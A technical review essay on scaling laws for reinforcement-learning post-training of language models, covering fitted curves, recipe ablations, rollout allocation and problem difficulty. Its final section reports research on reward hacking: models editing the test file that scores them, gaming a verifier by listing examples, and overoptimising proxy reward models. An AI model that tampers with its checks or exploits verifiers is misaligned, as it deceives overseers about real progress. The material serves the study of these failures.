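At 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours, the curves agree to within 0.003. No realistic measurement could separate them, since even with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, sampling noise can give the pass rate a standard deviation of up to 0.004. Yet at 64,000 GPU-hours, one forecaster expects a pass rate of 0.58 and the other 0.70. The curves can agree early and differ later because a later midpoint and a gentler slope can offset a higher ceiling until the curve has clearly bent.

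At 8,000 GPU-hours, the gap would be 0.016, which careful measurement could detect, although another run of the same recipe might differ by as much. By 16,000 GPU-hours, the gap is 0.047, which is large enough to nearly settle the question. Settling it therefore requires a longer run, which the forecast was supposed to make unnecessary.

Researchers have met this problem in practice. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on chess and then used RL on chess puzzles. They concluded that nobody can identify the ceiling reliably without runs long enough to level off, and most of theirs were not. They gave up on the ceiling and fitted only the local slope:

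$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + b\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

R_ref is the pass rate at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and b is the gain in pass rate from each tenfold increase in compute. This law is a straight-line approximation of the S-shaped law over the range before the curve saturates. It is more limited than the S-shaped law and must eventually fail, since a pass rate can't rise above 100%.

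The fitted ceiling can be quite stable once a run has gone on long enough. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the same S-shaped law to a cumulative solve rate, using the number of model generations in place of compute. Removing the last 30% of the data lowered the fitted ceiling by only 1.6%, and randomly dropping half of the points gave ceilings with a standard deviation of 1.1%. The researchers still treat the fits as an additional measure, not a substitute for long runs. That seems right, because randomly dropping points from a finished curve still leaves points on the plateau, which makes it a much easier test than stopping before the curve starts to flatten.

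### What moved the ceiling

The same difficulty affects the comparisons that Khatri and colleagues used to design ScaleRL. They first tested individual choices in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours and went further only with variants that proved stable. Ceilings fitted to these shorter runs are less reliable than those fitted to the long runs, but some of the differences between variants were many times the margin of error.

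The most surprising one concerned arithmetic. In a typical run on 80 GPUs, 64 generate rollouts and 16 update the model. The two groups run different software, so they can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token even when their copies of the model are identical. The update depends on the ratio between those probabilities. Suppose, to exaggerate, that the generating GPUs give a token a probability of 0.50 and the training GPUs give it 0.55. The ratio is then 1.10 before the model has learned anything, which is already halfway from 1 to a clipping limit of 1.2.

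The mismatch is worst in the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities. Switching that layer to 32-bit precision on both sides raised the baseline's fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, with the same tasks, reward and model size. Even a perfect curve fitted to the first version would have underestimated what RL could do for the model.

The loss, the formula that turns advantages into an update, also affected the ceiling. The baseline used the loss from DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit. If a token in a correct rollout has become three times as probable since the model generated it, its ratio of 3 exceeds the limit of about 1.26 and the token drops out of the update. An alternative called CISPO keeps the token and weights its contribution by 3, reducing only ratios above a cap (4, say) to that cap. A third loss, GSPO, uses one ratio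 for the whole rollout instead of one for each token. Both CISPO and GSPO reached substantially higher ceilings than DAPO.

DAPO's clipping limit also affected the ceiling, A, which rose and then fell as the limit increased. CISPO performed about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8. This makes it easier to forecast, because a developer who picks a slightly wrong cap still gets much the same curve. GSPO was also insensitive to the exact clipping limit once the researchers had found the right order of magnitude, but some of its runs diverged partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed this on the 8B model but not on Scout.

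A large batch is the clearest example of a setting that looks bad early and good late. With 768 rollouts per update, the fitted curve had a ceiling of 0.610 and a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours. With 2,048 rollouts, the ceiling was 0.645, but the midpoint was 10,909 GPU-hours. If both runs started at a pass rate of 0.30, the fitted curves cross at about 38,000 GPU-hours. At 16,000 GPU-hours, the smaller batch would be ahead by about 7 points, so anyone who compared them then would choose it.

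Khatri and colleagues also rebuilt several developers' published recipes and ran them on their own model and data. Their version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, as more rollouts hit the length limit. In their slides for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they warn that more training can't make up for a recipe's low performance ceiling.

The distinction between choices that raise the ceiling and choices that only speed up the approach to it is less clear than in the slides. The slides list the data curriculum under efficiency, but the ceiling was higher in experiments that dropped problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time. PipelineRL is also ambiguous. In this scheme, the generating GPUs receive new parameters as soon as an update is ready, even in the middle of a rollout. It clearly raised B by cutting idle time. The main text describes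 its ceiling as similar to that of the conventional scheme, but an appendix lists it among the few choices that shift the ceiling. Small differences in A are hard to classify because the runs are short and the error margin is 0.02.

### What happened when the choices were combined

After assembling ScaleRL from the best-performing choices, the researchers undid one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all the choices that had seemed decisive earlier now seemed minor, and the versions' ceilings were all within the 0.02 margin of one another. Going back to the DAPO loss slowed learning somewhat (B fell from 2.01 to 1.77 when the researchers refitted the curves with a shared ceiling) but left A about the same. Dropping the 32-bit output layer, which had added 9 points in the baseline, made little difference.

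Several of these choices plausibly fix overlapping problems. Numerical mismatch harms training by distorting the probability ratio, so fixing the mismatch helps less when the loss already tolerates distorted ratios. If the problems do overlap, a developer who measured each improvement separately on the baseline and added up the gains would forecast too high a ceiling for the combined recipe.

A component that has a minor effect on one model can matter more on another. For example, removing the 32-bit output layer from the full recipe hurt performance on Scout. Khatri and colleagues therefore kept all the components to guard against instability in settings they had not tried.

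The researchers refined a recipe until it trained smoothly, then showed that smooth training can be extrapolated. They limit their claim to stable recipes, but a developer with a new recipe doesn't know in advance whether it will be stable. The baseline for these comparisons broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 3,000 would have given a confident forecast of a plateau that the run never reached. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that S-shaped curves described most RL runs well but could not be fitted to some unstable ones. For those, the researchers took the best score before the collapse as the ceiling, which is a sensible way to report results but doesn't help with forecasting.

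### A law with no ceiling

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a different formula to a wider range of model sizes. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO, and tested them on 500 held-out problems from the same source. Their measure is test loss, which here simply means the share of problems the model gets wrong. It follows

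$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

where N is again the number of parameters and C is now in FLOPs. The slope k(N) says how fast errors fall. It grows with model size but approaches a limit, K_max, and reaches half of that limit at N₀ parameters. E(N) sets the height of each model's line.

For the base models (those without prior instruction training), one fit gave K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion. The slope for a 7B model is then 0.047, so ten times the compute multiplies its error rate by 0.90. For a 72B model, the slope is 0.114 and the factor is 0.77. To reduce the error rate from 70% to 50%, the 72B model would need about 19 times the compute and the 7B model about 1,300 times. Both lines are equally straight, so the forecast for the 7B model is reliable even though its return is very poor.

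Tan and colleagues made two kinds of forecast. They predicted the rest of each model's training from its early steps, and they used models up to 32B to predict how quickly the 72B model would learn. The second kind is more ambitious, since Khatri and colleagues only extended runs already under way. Tan and colleagues' forecasts for the 72B model worked well. For the base version, the fit to smaller models gives a slope of 0.122, compared with 0.114 when the fit includes the 72B model's own early training. For the instruction-trained version, both slopes are 0.103. But the formula has no rule for E(N), so it predicts how fast a new model's errors will fall better than it predicts their level.

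The paper reports R² values (the share of variation that a fit explains) above 0.99 throughout, including for Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B. Those values are less impressive than they sound because each covers a whole family of models with very different losses. Among the Qwen base models, the average test loss ranged from 0.94 for the smallest to 0.44 for the largest, and a formula can explain most of that variation just by getting each model's average loss right. The repeated runs are more informative. Over three repeats, the standard deviation of the loss was between 0.006 and 0.015 for the Qwen models, similar to what Khatri and colleagues found, but 0.042 for the 70B Llama model. An error of that size, about 4 percentage points, would hide many of the differences that a planner cares about.

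This law has no ceiling. It predicts that any model's error rate will fall to zero with enough compute, whereas the S-shaped law predicts that it will stop at 35% or 40%. Although the two laws can't both be right in the long run, both can fit the range that researchers have measured. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fit their own data with an S-shaped law that includes a minimum error rate. When fitted to only the first 30% of the training steps, it also closely matched the rest of each curve. To apply it to the 72B model, however, they had to set two of its parameters from that model's own results. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical reason for the overlap by deriving both an S-shaped and a log-linear law as local approximations to the same learning process. A developer therefore can't determine whether there is a ceiling from a good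 fit over a limited range.

Tan and colleagues also varied how often a 7B model repeated its training problems, which a forecast normally holds fixed. With the total amount of training held constant, the model did about as well when it practised a smaller set of problems up to 25 times each as when every problem was new, but it overfitted at 100 repetitions. Within those limits, forecasters can count total training and ignore how many of the problems are distinct.

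Using fewer rollouts per problem worked better on a small budget, and using more worked better on a large one, so the best setting at pilot scale isn't the best for the full run. Khatri and colleagues, however, saw little effect when they varied the number of rollouts per problem and adjusted the number of problems per update to keep the total batch fixed. Their ceilings for 8, 16, 24 and 32 rollouts ranged from 0.585 to 0.610, with no consistent trend.

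### Log-linear gains at Meta and Microsoft

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) claims "smooth, predictable gains" from RL on a commercial model. One plot shows pass@1 and pass@16 on the training data rising by about the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles. Another shows accuracy on held-out tasks rising smoothly.

If the plots are representative, they are evidence that smooth RL curves occur in large product-scale runs as well as in research on mathematics problems. The growth in pass@16 also suggests that the model was learning to solve more of the problems, not just solving the same ones more consistently.

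But Meta only described a curve, which isn't enough for a forecast. The announcement gives no fitted formula, margin of error, list of tasks, or prediction made before the later points came in. It measures compute in steps without giving GPU-hours, and steps can use different amounts of compute, especially since a penalty on thinking time changed the length of Muse Spark's rollouts during training. A line that is straight against the logarithm of steps could therefore bend when plotted against compute. Outsiders can't fill these gaps because, as *Life After Llama* notes, Meta hasn't disclosed the model's size, architecture, training data or methods.

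Two months later, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) similarly reported log-linear improvement over many thousands of RL steps, with plots for competition mathematics, programming problems and software repair. Each point in the mathematics and programming plots is an average over three neighbouring checkpoints, which makes any curve look smoother.

Log-linear growth is also weak evidence about where a run will end up. In the made-up example with a ceiling of 0.60, the pass rate goes from 0.36 to 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.54 as compute doubles four times. With a little noise, those points would look like a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis. Someone who extended the line at 4.5 percentage points per doubling would forecast 0.63 after two more doublings, but the actual pass rate would be 0.58.

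## How do the starting model and the difficulty of the problems change the returns?

RL can reinforce correct behaviour only when the model produces it, so the return on a training budget depends on how often the starting model solves the training problems. A problem set that is hard for one model may be easy for another, and the best training settings can differ between the two.

### Groups with nothing to compare

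GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its rollouts get the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. For a model that solves a problem with probability p and makes n independent rollouts, the chance of such an uninformative group is

$$p^n + (1-p)^n$$

With p = 0.01 and n = 16, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85, so about 85% of groups are uninformative. With n = 512, the share falls to 0.6%.

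| Chance of solving the problem | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 512 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% | 60% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% | about 0 |

Larger groups don't produce more correct answers per rollout, so any benefit from them has to come from steadier updates. At p = 0.01, 512 rollouts contain about five correct answers on average, whether the developer samples all of them on one problem or 16 on each of 32 problems.

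Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, give one account of that benefit. For small learning rates, they derive the accuracy gained per rollout as

$$\mathcal{E} = \mu_p\,\frac{\eta}{n} - \mu_n\left(\frac{\eta}{n}\right)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and μ_p and μ_n don't depend on η or n. If η/n is small, the model learns slowly but safely. If it is too large, the second term wins and training makes the model worse. Uninformative groups push a run in that direction by reducing the effective number of rollouts. At p = 0.01 and n = 16, only 2.4 rollouts per problem carry a signal on average, so the effective ratio is nearly seven times the one the developer chose. A learning rate that works on moderate problems can therefore destabilise training on hard ones.

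### How many rollouts per problem

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of rollouts, C:

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

B_p is the number of problems in each update, n is the number of rollouts per problem and M is the number of updates. With 32 problems per update, a million rollouts are enough for about 3,900 updates at n = 8, but only 61 at n = 512. The researchers counted rollouts instead of tokens because nobody knows before a run how long the rollouts will be.

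The experiments took about 120,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200 chips and covered three starting models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. The main experiments used mathematics problems sorted by how often the Qwen2.5 model solved them in 16 tries. It solved each problem in the easy set 30–60% of the time and each problem in the hard set at most once.

On both sets, the best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget and then stopped rising. Small groups of rollouts improved quickly and levelled off early, while large groups started slowly and kept improving for longer. On the easy set, with 32 problems per update, the best number stopped rising at 512, and groups as large as 2,048 did no better. Khatri and colleagues found that the number of rollouts had little effect, but they only varied it from 8 to 32.

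On the hard set, groups of 512 finished with lower performance than smaller groups, which is surprising given the table above. Cheng, Xie and colleagues explain that very large groups use much of the budget on problems that stay unsolved anyway. Smaller groups leave room for more updates on the problems where the model has begun to succeed.

The best group size also depends on the metric. On hard problems, it was larger for solving a problem at least once in four attempts than for solving it on all four. On easy problems, the reverse was true. A developer who wants a reliable model should therefore divide the same budget differently from one who wants a model that occasionally solves a hard problem.

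In theory, more updates should work better than larger groups when training on a single problem. The researchers attribute the opposite result to interference, in which learning one problem damages performance on another (as in ray interference). Even on the easy set, where the model started with a reasonable chance of solving each problem, its success rate on some problems was near zero by the end of training. At equal compute, success rates were more even across problems with groups of 128 than with groups of 8.

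The best group size stops growing at a point that depends on the model and the data. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, it stopped at 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting. For the Qwen3 and Llama models, larger groups again beat groups of 8 at high budgets, but on easy problems their validation results flattened or fell at a group size of 128. A developer can apply the general rule of using larger groups as the budget grows, but needs new experiments to find out how large. Even then, the rule only helps with allocating a budget, not with predicting the resulting score.

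### Entropy collapse and its opposite

Difficulty also affects whether a run stays stable. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A model that gives two tokens 50% each has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and one that gives them 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.06 nats.

On easy problems, RL finds correct rollouts immediately and quickly makes them more probable. Entropy can then collapse, meaning that the model keeps producing nearly the same answer, and improvement stalls. To prevent this, developers add two regularisers to the training objective: an entropy bonus, which encourages varied outputs, and GRPO's usual KL penalty, which discourages drift. Cheng, Xie and colleagues got their best results on the easy set with both.

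On the hard set, the same regularisers destabilised training. Most groups contain no success, so the reward provides no learning signal, but the entropy bonus still pushes the model to be more random. A rare success gets a large advantage (3.87 if it is the only one in 16 rollouts), which causes a large update towards that response. Entropy and rollout length can then rise sharply.

In a test of part of this explanation, switching off the regularisers for groups with identical rewards reduced the instability but didn't remove it, so rare successes probably contribute to it too. Training was most stable and reward was highest without any regularisers.

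Problems get easier for the model as it trains, which complicates forecasting. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which the share of groups with 7 or 8 correct rollouts out of 8 grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, which a program can check.) Settings that suited the problems at the start may no longer suit them later.

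### Making a first success possible

If a model never solves a problem, a developer can train it on some solutions before starting RL. Chen, Gao and Wu took a competition problem that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had failed to solve in 4,096 attempts. They fine-tuned the model to imitate 50 correct solutions written by a stronger model, QwQ-32B. It then solved the problem in 7 of 512 attempts.

With groups of 16, about 80% of groups would still have been uninformative. The researchers used groups of 512, which reduces that share to below 0.1%, and after 50 updates the model's accuracy on the problem reached 80%. To check whether it had only memorised the answer, they made eight harder versions of the problem by changing its parameters. The model could already solve some of these before further training, and after 80 more updates its accuracy on them also passed 80%.

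This demonstration covers one problem, but it shows how sharply the return can depend on the starting model. After the fine-tuning, 50 RL updates produced a gain of nearly 80 percentage points, whereas the same number would probably have produced none before it.

A broader experiment started from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and used problems in combinatorics and probability. After fine-tuning on one solution for each of 32,000 problems, the model scored 2.5% on held-out problems, and RL with the ScaleRL recipe raised that to 5.8%. Fine-tuning instead on several solutions for each of fewer problems gave a score of 4.3%, and RL with larger groups where progress stalled raised that to 14.2%. The score before RL was therefore a poor guide to how much RL would add.

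### Forecasting RL from pretraining

Shen and colleagues fitted straight lines to RL on chess puzzles and also studied how those lines depend on pretraining. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then fine-tuned them on reasoning traces made of chess moves. Finally, they trained the models with RL on puzzles, rewarding only fully correct solutions. The RL comparison covers 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, using models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters.

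Pretraining loss predicted performance after RL very well. When the researchers ranked the runs by each, the correlation was 0.93 in size at 10¹⁶ FLOPs of RL and 0.99 at 10²⁰. The models' scores just before RL followed pretraining loss less closely. The slope of the RL line rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. They combined these findings in one law:

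$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

R is pass@1, L is pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C is RL compute. The function f sets the height of the line at the reference compute C_ref, and g sets its slope. In the researchers' refits, ten times as many pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the pass@1 gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. More pretraining therefore gave RL a better start and also increased the gain from additional RL compute.

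To test the law, they left out one run at a time and forecast it from the others. The typical error was 1.0 percentage point when they used the run's measured pretraining loss, and 1.9 when they had to forecast the loss too. When they left out every run of the largest size, the typical error grew to 4.8 points. That last test is closest to a developer's problem, which is to plan a bigger run from small ones. The law also predicted a run's overall level better than the shape of its curve. With forecast losses, it fit the typical run worse than a flat line at that run's average, partly because some runs hardly changed.

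The law applies to puzzles of intermediate difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, the 200M and 680M models soon approached their maximum, so their slopes were low. A stronger starting model can therefore make the return on RL look worse only because it leaves less to gain.

To see whether the pattern extends beyond chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1B language model on mathematical text, saved 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning and RL. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again performed better after RL, and the slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the token count. But all the checkpoints came from one model, whose loss fell as its token count rose, so this experiment can't separate the effects of loss and token count.

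### Sharpening old abilities or adding new ones

Some researchers think RL sharpens the starting model, making it more likely to give correct answers that it could already produce occasionally. Others think RL can teach the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for sharpening. It compares models before and after RL on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version with 128 attempts per problem. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the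 share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses probably don't explain why the base model can solve mathematics problems when given hundreds of attempts. The researchers read its reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, and for 24 of them they found at least one correct line of reasoning. The code results were similar, and passing a full set of tests by luck is much harder than guessing a number. Lower entropy didn't fully explain the RL-trained model's disadvantage at large k, which remained when the researchers made its outputs as varied as the base model's. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, however, did extend what a model could solve.

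Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained with much more RL could overtake its base model. ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, argues that it could. As Chen, Gao and Wu summarise the paper, prolonged RL can itself extend the range of problems a model can solve.

Training for longer doesn't always have that effect. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7B model on the same mathematics problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the set. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

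They nevertheless dispute the conclusion that RL adds nothing. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 is already almost 1. More practice on the problem can't raise that figure, but it can narrow the model's behaviour and make it lose rare successes on other problems. Most updates in an ordinary run come from problems with at least one success, so pass@256 can fall overall even if the model learns to solve some new problems. The argument is a little too strong, since one success in eight attempts can also come from a problem with a 1% success rate, where pass@256 is 92% and can still rise.

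Their experiments support the main point. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, though more went from solvable to unsolved. Some of these changes are probably chance, because a model with a 0.2% success rate fails all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would get no training signal from these problems, because it subtracts the group's mean score and all eight scores are the same. But the researchers scored wrong answers −1, and an algorithm that doesn't subtract the mean can use that score to make those answers less likely.

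Chess shows the effects of RL in more detail, because researchers can calculate a model's probability for every legal move. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves more often, which helps explain why pass@16 hardly improved in the larger models. These results are compatible with the view that RL sharpens what a model can already do, since the low-probability moves were available to the model before RL. However, a uniform sharpening of the whole policy fitted the changes only moderately well.

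Other papers from 2026 also disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* concludes that RL changes a model's final outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that RL strengthens steps the model can already perform until it can chain them into solutions it couldn't produce before. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* finds that sharpening is safest when correct answers are already common, and that problems a model solves only through repeated sampling are most at risk from it.

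### Knowing the steps without finding the solution

Whether RL creates abilities may depend on what the starting model can do. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) suggests measuring two things separately before RL, whether the model ever produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step when told to. A model that can do both only needs RL to amplify what it can already do. A model that can do the steps but almost never finds a full solution has to learn to combine them. A model that can't do the steps probably needs other training first.

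To test this, Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 41572 becomes 15724. The other adds 3 to the first digit, so 41572 becomes 71572 (9 wraps round to 2). The RL problems required sequences of two to four operations, including both kinds. The table gives results for models that had mastered both operations. Some of these models had also seen 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the operations.

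| Model | Combinations seen | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2% | 86.8% | 53.3% | 97.1% |

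Two of the three models could perform each operation almost perfectly but gained nothing from RL, because they never found a complete solution to reinforce. A hundred worked examples of combining the operations were enough for Qwen3 to start gaining from RL. Its pass@64, the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts, then rose from 18.0% to 48.2%, so RL did more than raise its success rate on problems it already solved often.

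Gemma's improvement would have been hard to predict from its held-out results. Before RL, it solved none of the 150 held-out problems in 64 attempts at each, yet RL raised its pass@1 to 47.6%. Qu later found that before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Testing it on the training problems would therefore have given a sign that RL could help, which the held-out test did not.

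The results support the first of Qu's measurements more than the second. Some models that had seen the second operation only inside worked combinations failed almost every direct test of it, but still improved under RL. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that testing individual steps improves a forecast, and that the tasks are far simpler than real mathematics or programming.

### What each view implies for a forecast

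If RL only sharpens, a developer can estimate a ceiling before running RL by measuring the base model's pass@k at a large k. But the result can fall far below this ceiling. In the runs by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 after RL was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 with each of six algorithms. The ceiling also depends on the choice of k. A problem that the model solves in 0.1% of attempts has a 23% chance of being solved at least once in 256 attempts and a 98% chance in 4,096. Pass@k is therefore more useful for identifying which problems RL might improve than for predicting how much a given budget will improve them.

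If RL can add abilities, even that ceiling is unreliable, and the timing of gains depends partly on luck. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 20,000 rollouts, roughly the rate that Gemma's six solved problems suggest. If that rate stays the same, the first success has a 5% chance of coming within 1,000 rollouts and a 5% chance of taking more than 60,000. Two runs with the same setup could therefore start improving at very different times. Averaging over many kinds of problem would even out these differences in timing, which may be why the chess law forecast average pass@1 fairly closely even though RL was sharpening some moves and discovering others.

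## What happens when training optimises an imperfect reward?

RL makes a model do more of whatever the verifier rewards, which isn't always what the developer wants. Developers use test suites as a proxy for working code, and reward models (networks trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer) as a proxy for human judgement. Either can give a bad rollout a high score. Such cases may be rare at first, but training makes high-scoring rollouts more likely, including the bad ones. With more compute, the reward can therefore keep rising while progress towards the real goal stalls or reverses.

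*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) expresses this with two probabilities. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward is

$$p = p_G + p_H$$

where p_G is the chance that a rollout is correct and p_H is the chance that it is wrong but accepted. Suppose a coding model starts with p_G = 0.40 and p_H = 0.05, and training moves both to 0.35. The reward rises from 0.45 to 0.70, although the model has become worse at coding. A developer who records only p would see the same rise if p_G had gone up to 0.65 and p_H had stayed at 0.05. (Verifier errors that strike at random are a different problem, because no behaviour can reliably exploit them.)

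### Gold and proxy rewards

Collecting enough human judgements to fit a curve is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. They then trained a policy to raise its score from a proxy, and recorded the gold model's scores for the same answers.

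Both scores rose at first. Later the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising, which the researchers call overoptimisation. They fitted the gold score in the RL runs with

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. D_KL is the KL divergence from that policy, which measures how far training has moved the model. To calculate it, take the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, and average over the new policy's answers. The constant a mostly sets the early gains, and b sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces them.

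The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero:

$$R'(d) = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*$$

Because b is inside an exponential, a small change in the quality of the reward can move the peak a long way. The table shows an illustrative case with a = 1.

| | b = 0.30 | b = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Best stopping point, d* | 10.3 | 7.6 |
| KL divergence at that point (nats) | 106 | 58 |
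| Gold score at that point | 3.09 | 2.51 |

Raising b by 10% lowers the best achievable score by 19%. Training also reaches that peak in about a quarter fewer steps, since d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps in Gao's runs without a KL penalty.

If a developer expected b to be 0.30 and trained to d = 10.3, but b was really 0.33, they would forecast a score of 3.09 and get 2.37. The forecast would be 30% too high. The score would be only 6% below the 2.51 they could have reached by stopping at the right time, because the curve is fairly flat near its peak. Most of the shortfall from the forecast therefore comes from the worse reward, and better timing can't recover it.

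Overoptimisation was quite predictable in these experiments. The same a worked for every proxy size, and b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the researchers could predict the peak score for different proxies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

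However, these forecasts need the gold score, which a developer doesn't have in a real run. The proxy score is available, but Gao and colleagues couldn't fit it satisfactorily, and their extrapolations were too low. They also warned that the laws might stop holding once a policy was capable enough to manipulate its reward actively.

### Hacking a test suite

Coding models can now edit the test that determines their reward. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle in which they had to reach a target by combining given numbers with arithmetic. The model received two files, one for its answer and one containing the test, and it could edit both. Passing the test earned the reward. The researchers separately checked the arithmetic against the original puzzle, so they could identify every rollout that passed without solving it.

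When eight models were trained with RL without fine-tuning first, only two learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the test, and 1.2% of those had cheated. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. During RL, however, the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90%, and the highest rates in the final evaluation were over 96%. As hacking increased, models stopped improving at the puzzle or got worse at it.

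The same treatment left Llama 3.1-8B with a hacking rate near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. A forecaster who knew the environment, the reward and the fine-tuning data would still have needed to know how susceptible the model was to hacking. The share of fine-tuning examples that showed cheating also mattered. In three small models, with the amount of data held fixed, hacking took off later when that share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%.

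Models can also exploit a verifier without tampering with anything. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes puzzles in which a model has to find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with verifiable rewards often just listed the direction of each train they had been shown, which was enough to pass. Models without such training didn't do this. The shortcut became more common on more complex puzzles and when models used more compute to answer.

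### Forecasting when hacking starts

A hack has to occur before RL can reinforce it, so it makes sense to measure how often it occurs before training. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a company experiment that secretly rewarded a 1-billion-parameter model for using a particular word. The prompt was to write a story about an ancient forest and didn't mention the word.

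| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before RL | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Words that were more common at the start generally became dominant sooner, and even the rarest appeared in close to half of the stories by the end. The lowest starting frequencies are probably imprecise, because they are exactly the percentages that one, two and three stories out of 640 would give. A developer who sampled a few hundred stories could easily have found no "Tuesday" and concluded that the word posed no risk.

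The difficulty of the legitimate task also affected how quickly the model took up the secret word. In another set of prompts, the model had to follow rules such as using no commas, and the secret word was "silver". When the model had to satisfy every rule to earn the visible reward, which it almost never did, half of the rollouts contained the word after 38 steps. It took 77 steps to reach that share when the model earned partial credit for a moderately hard set of rules. This makes sense if the algorithm grades rollouts against one another, because when they all do equally well or badly on the visible task, only the secret word makes their rewards differ.

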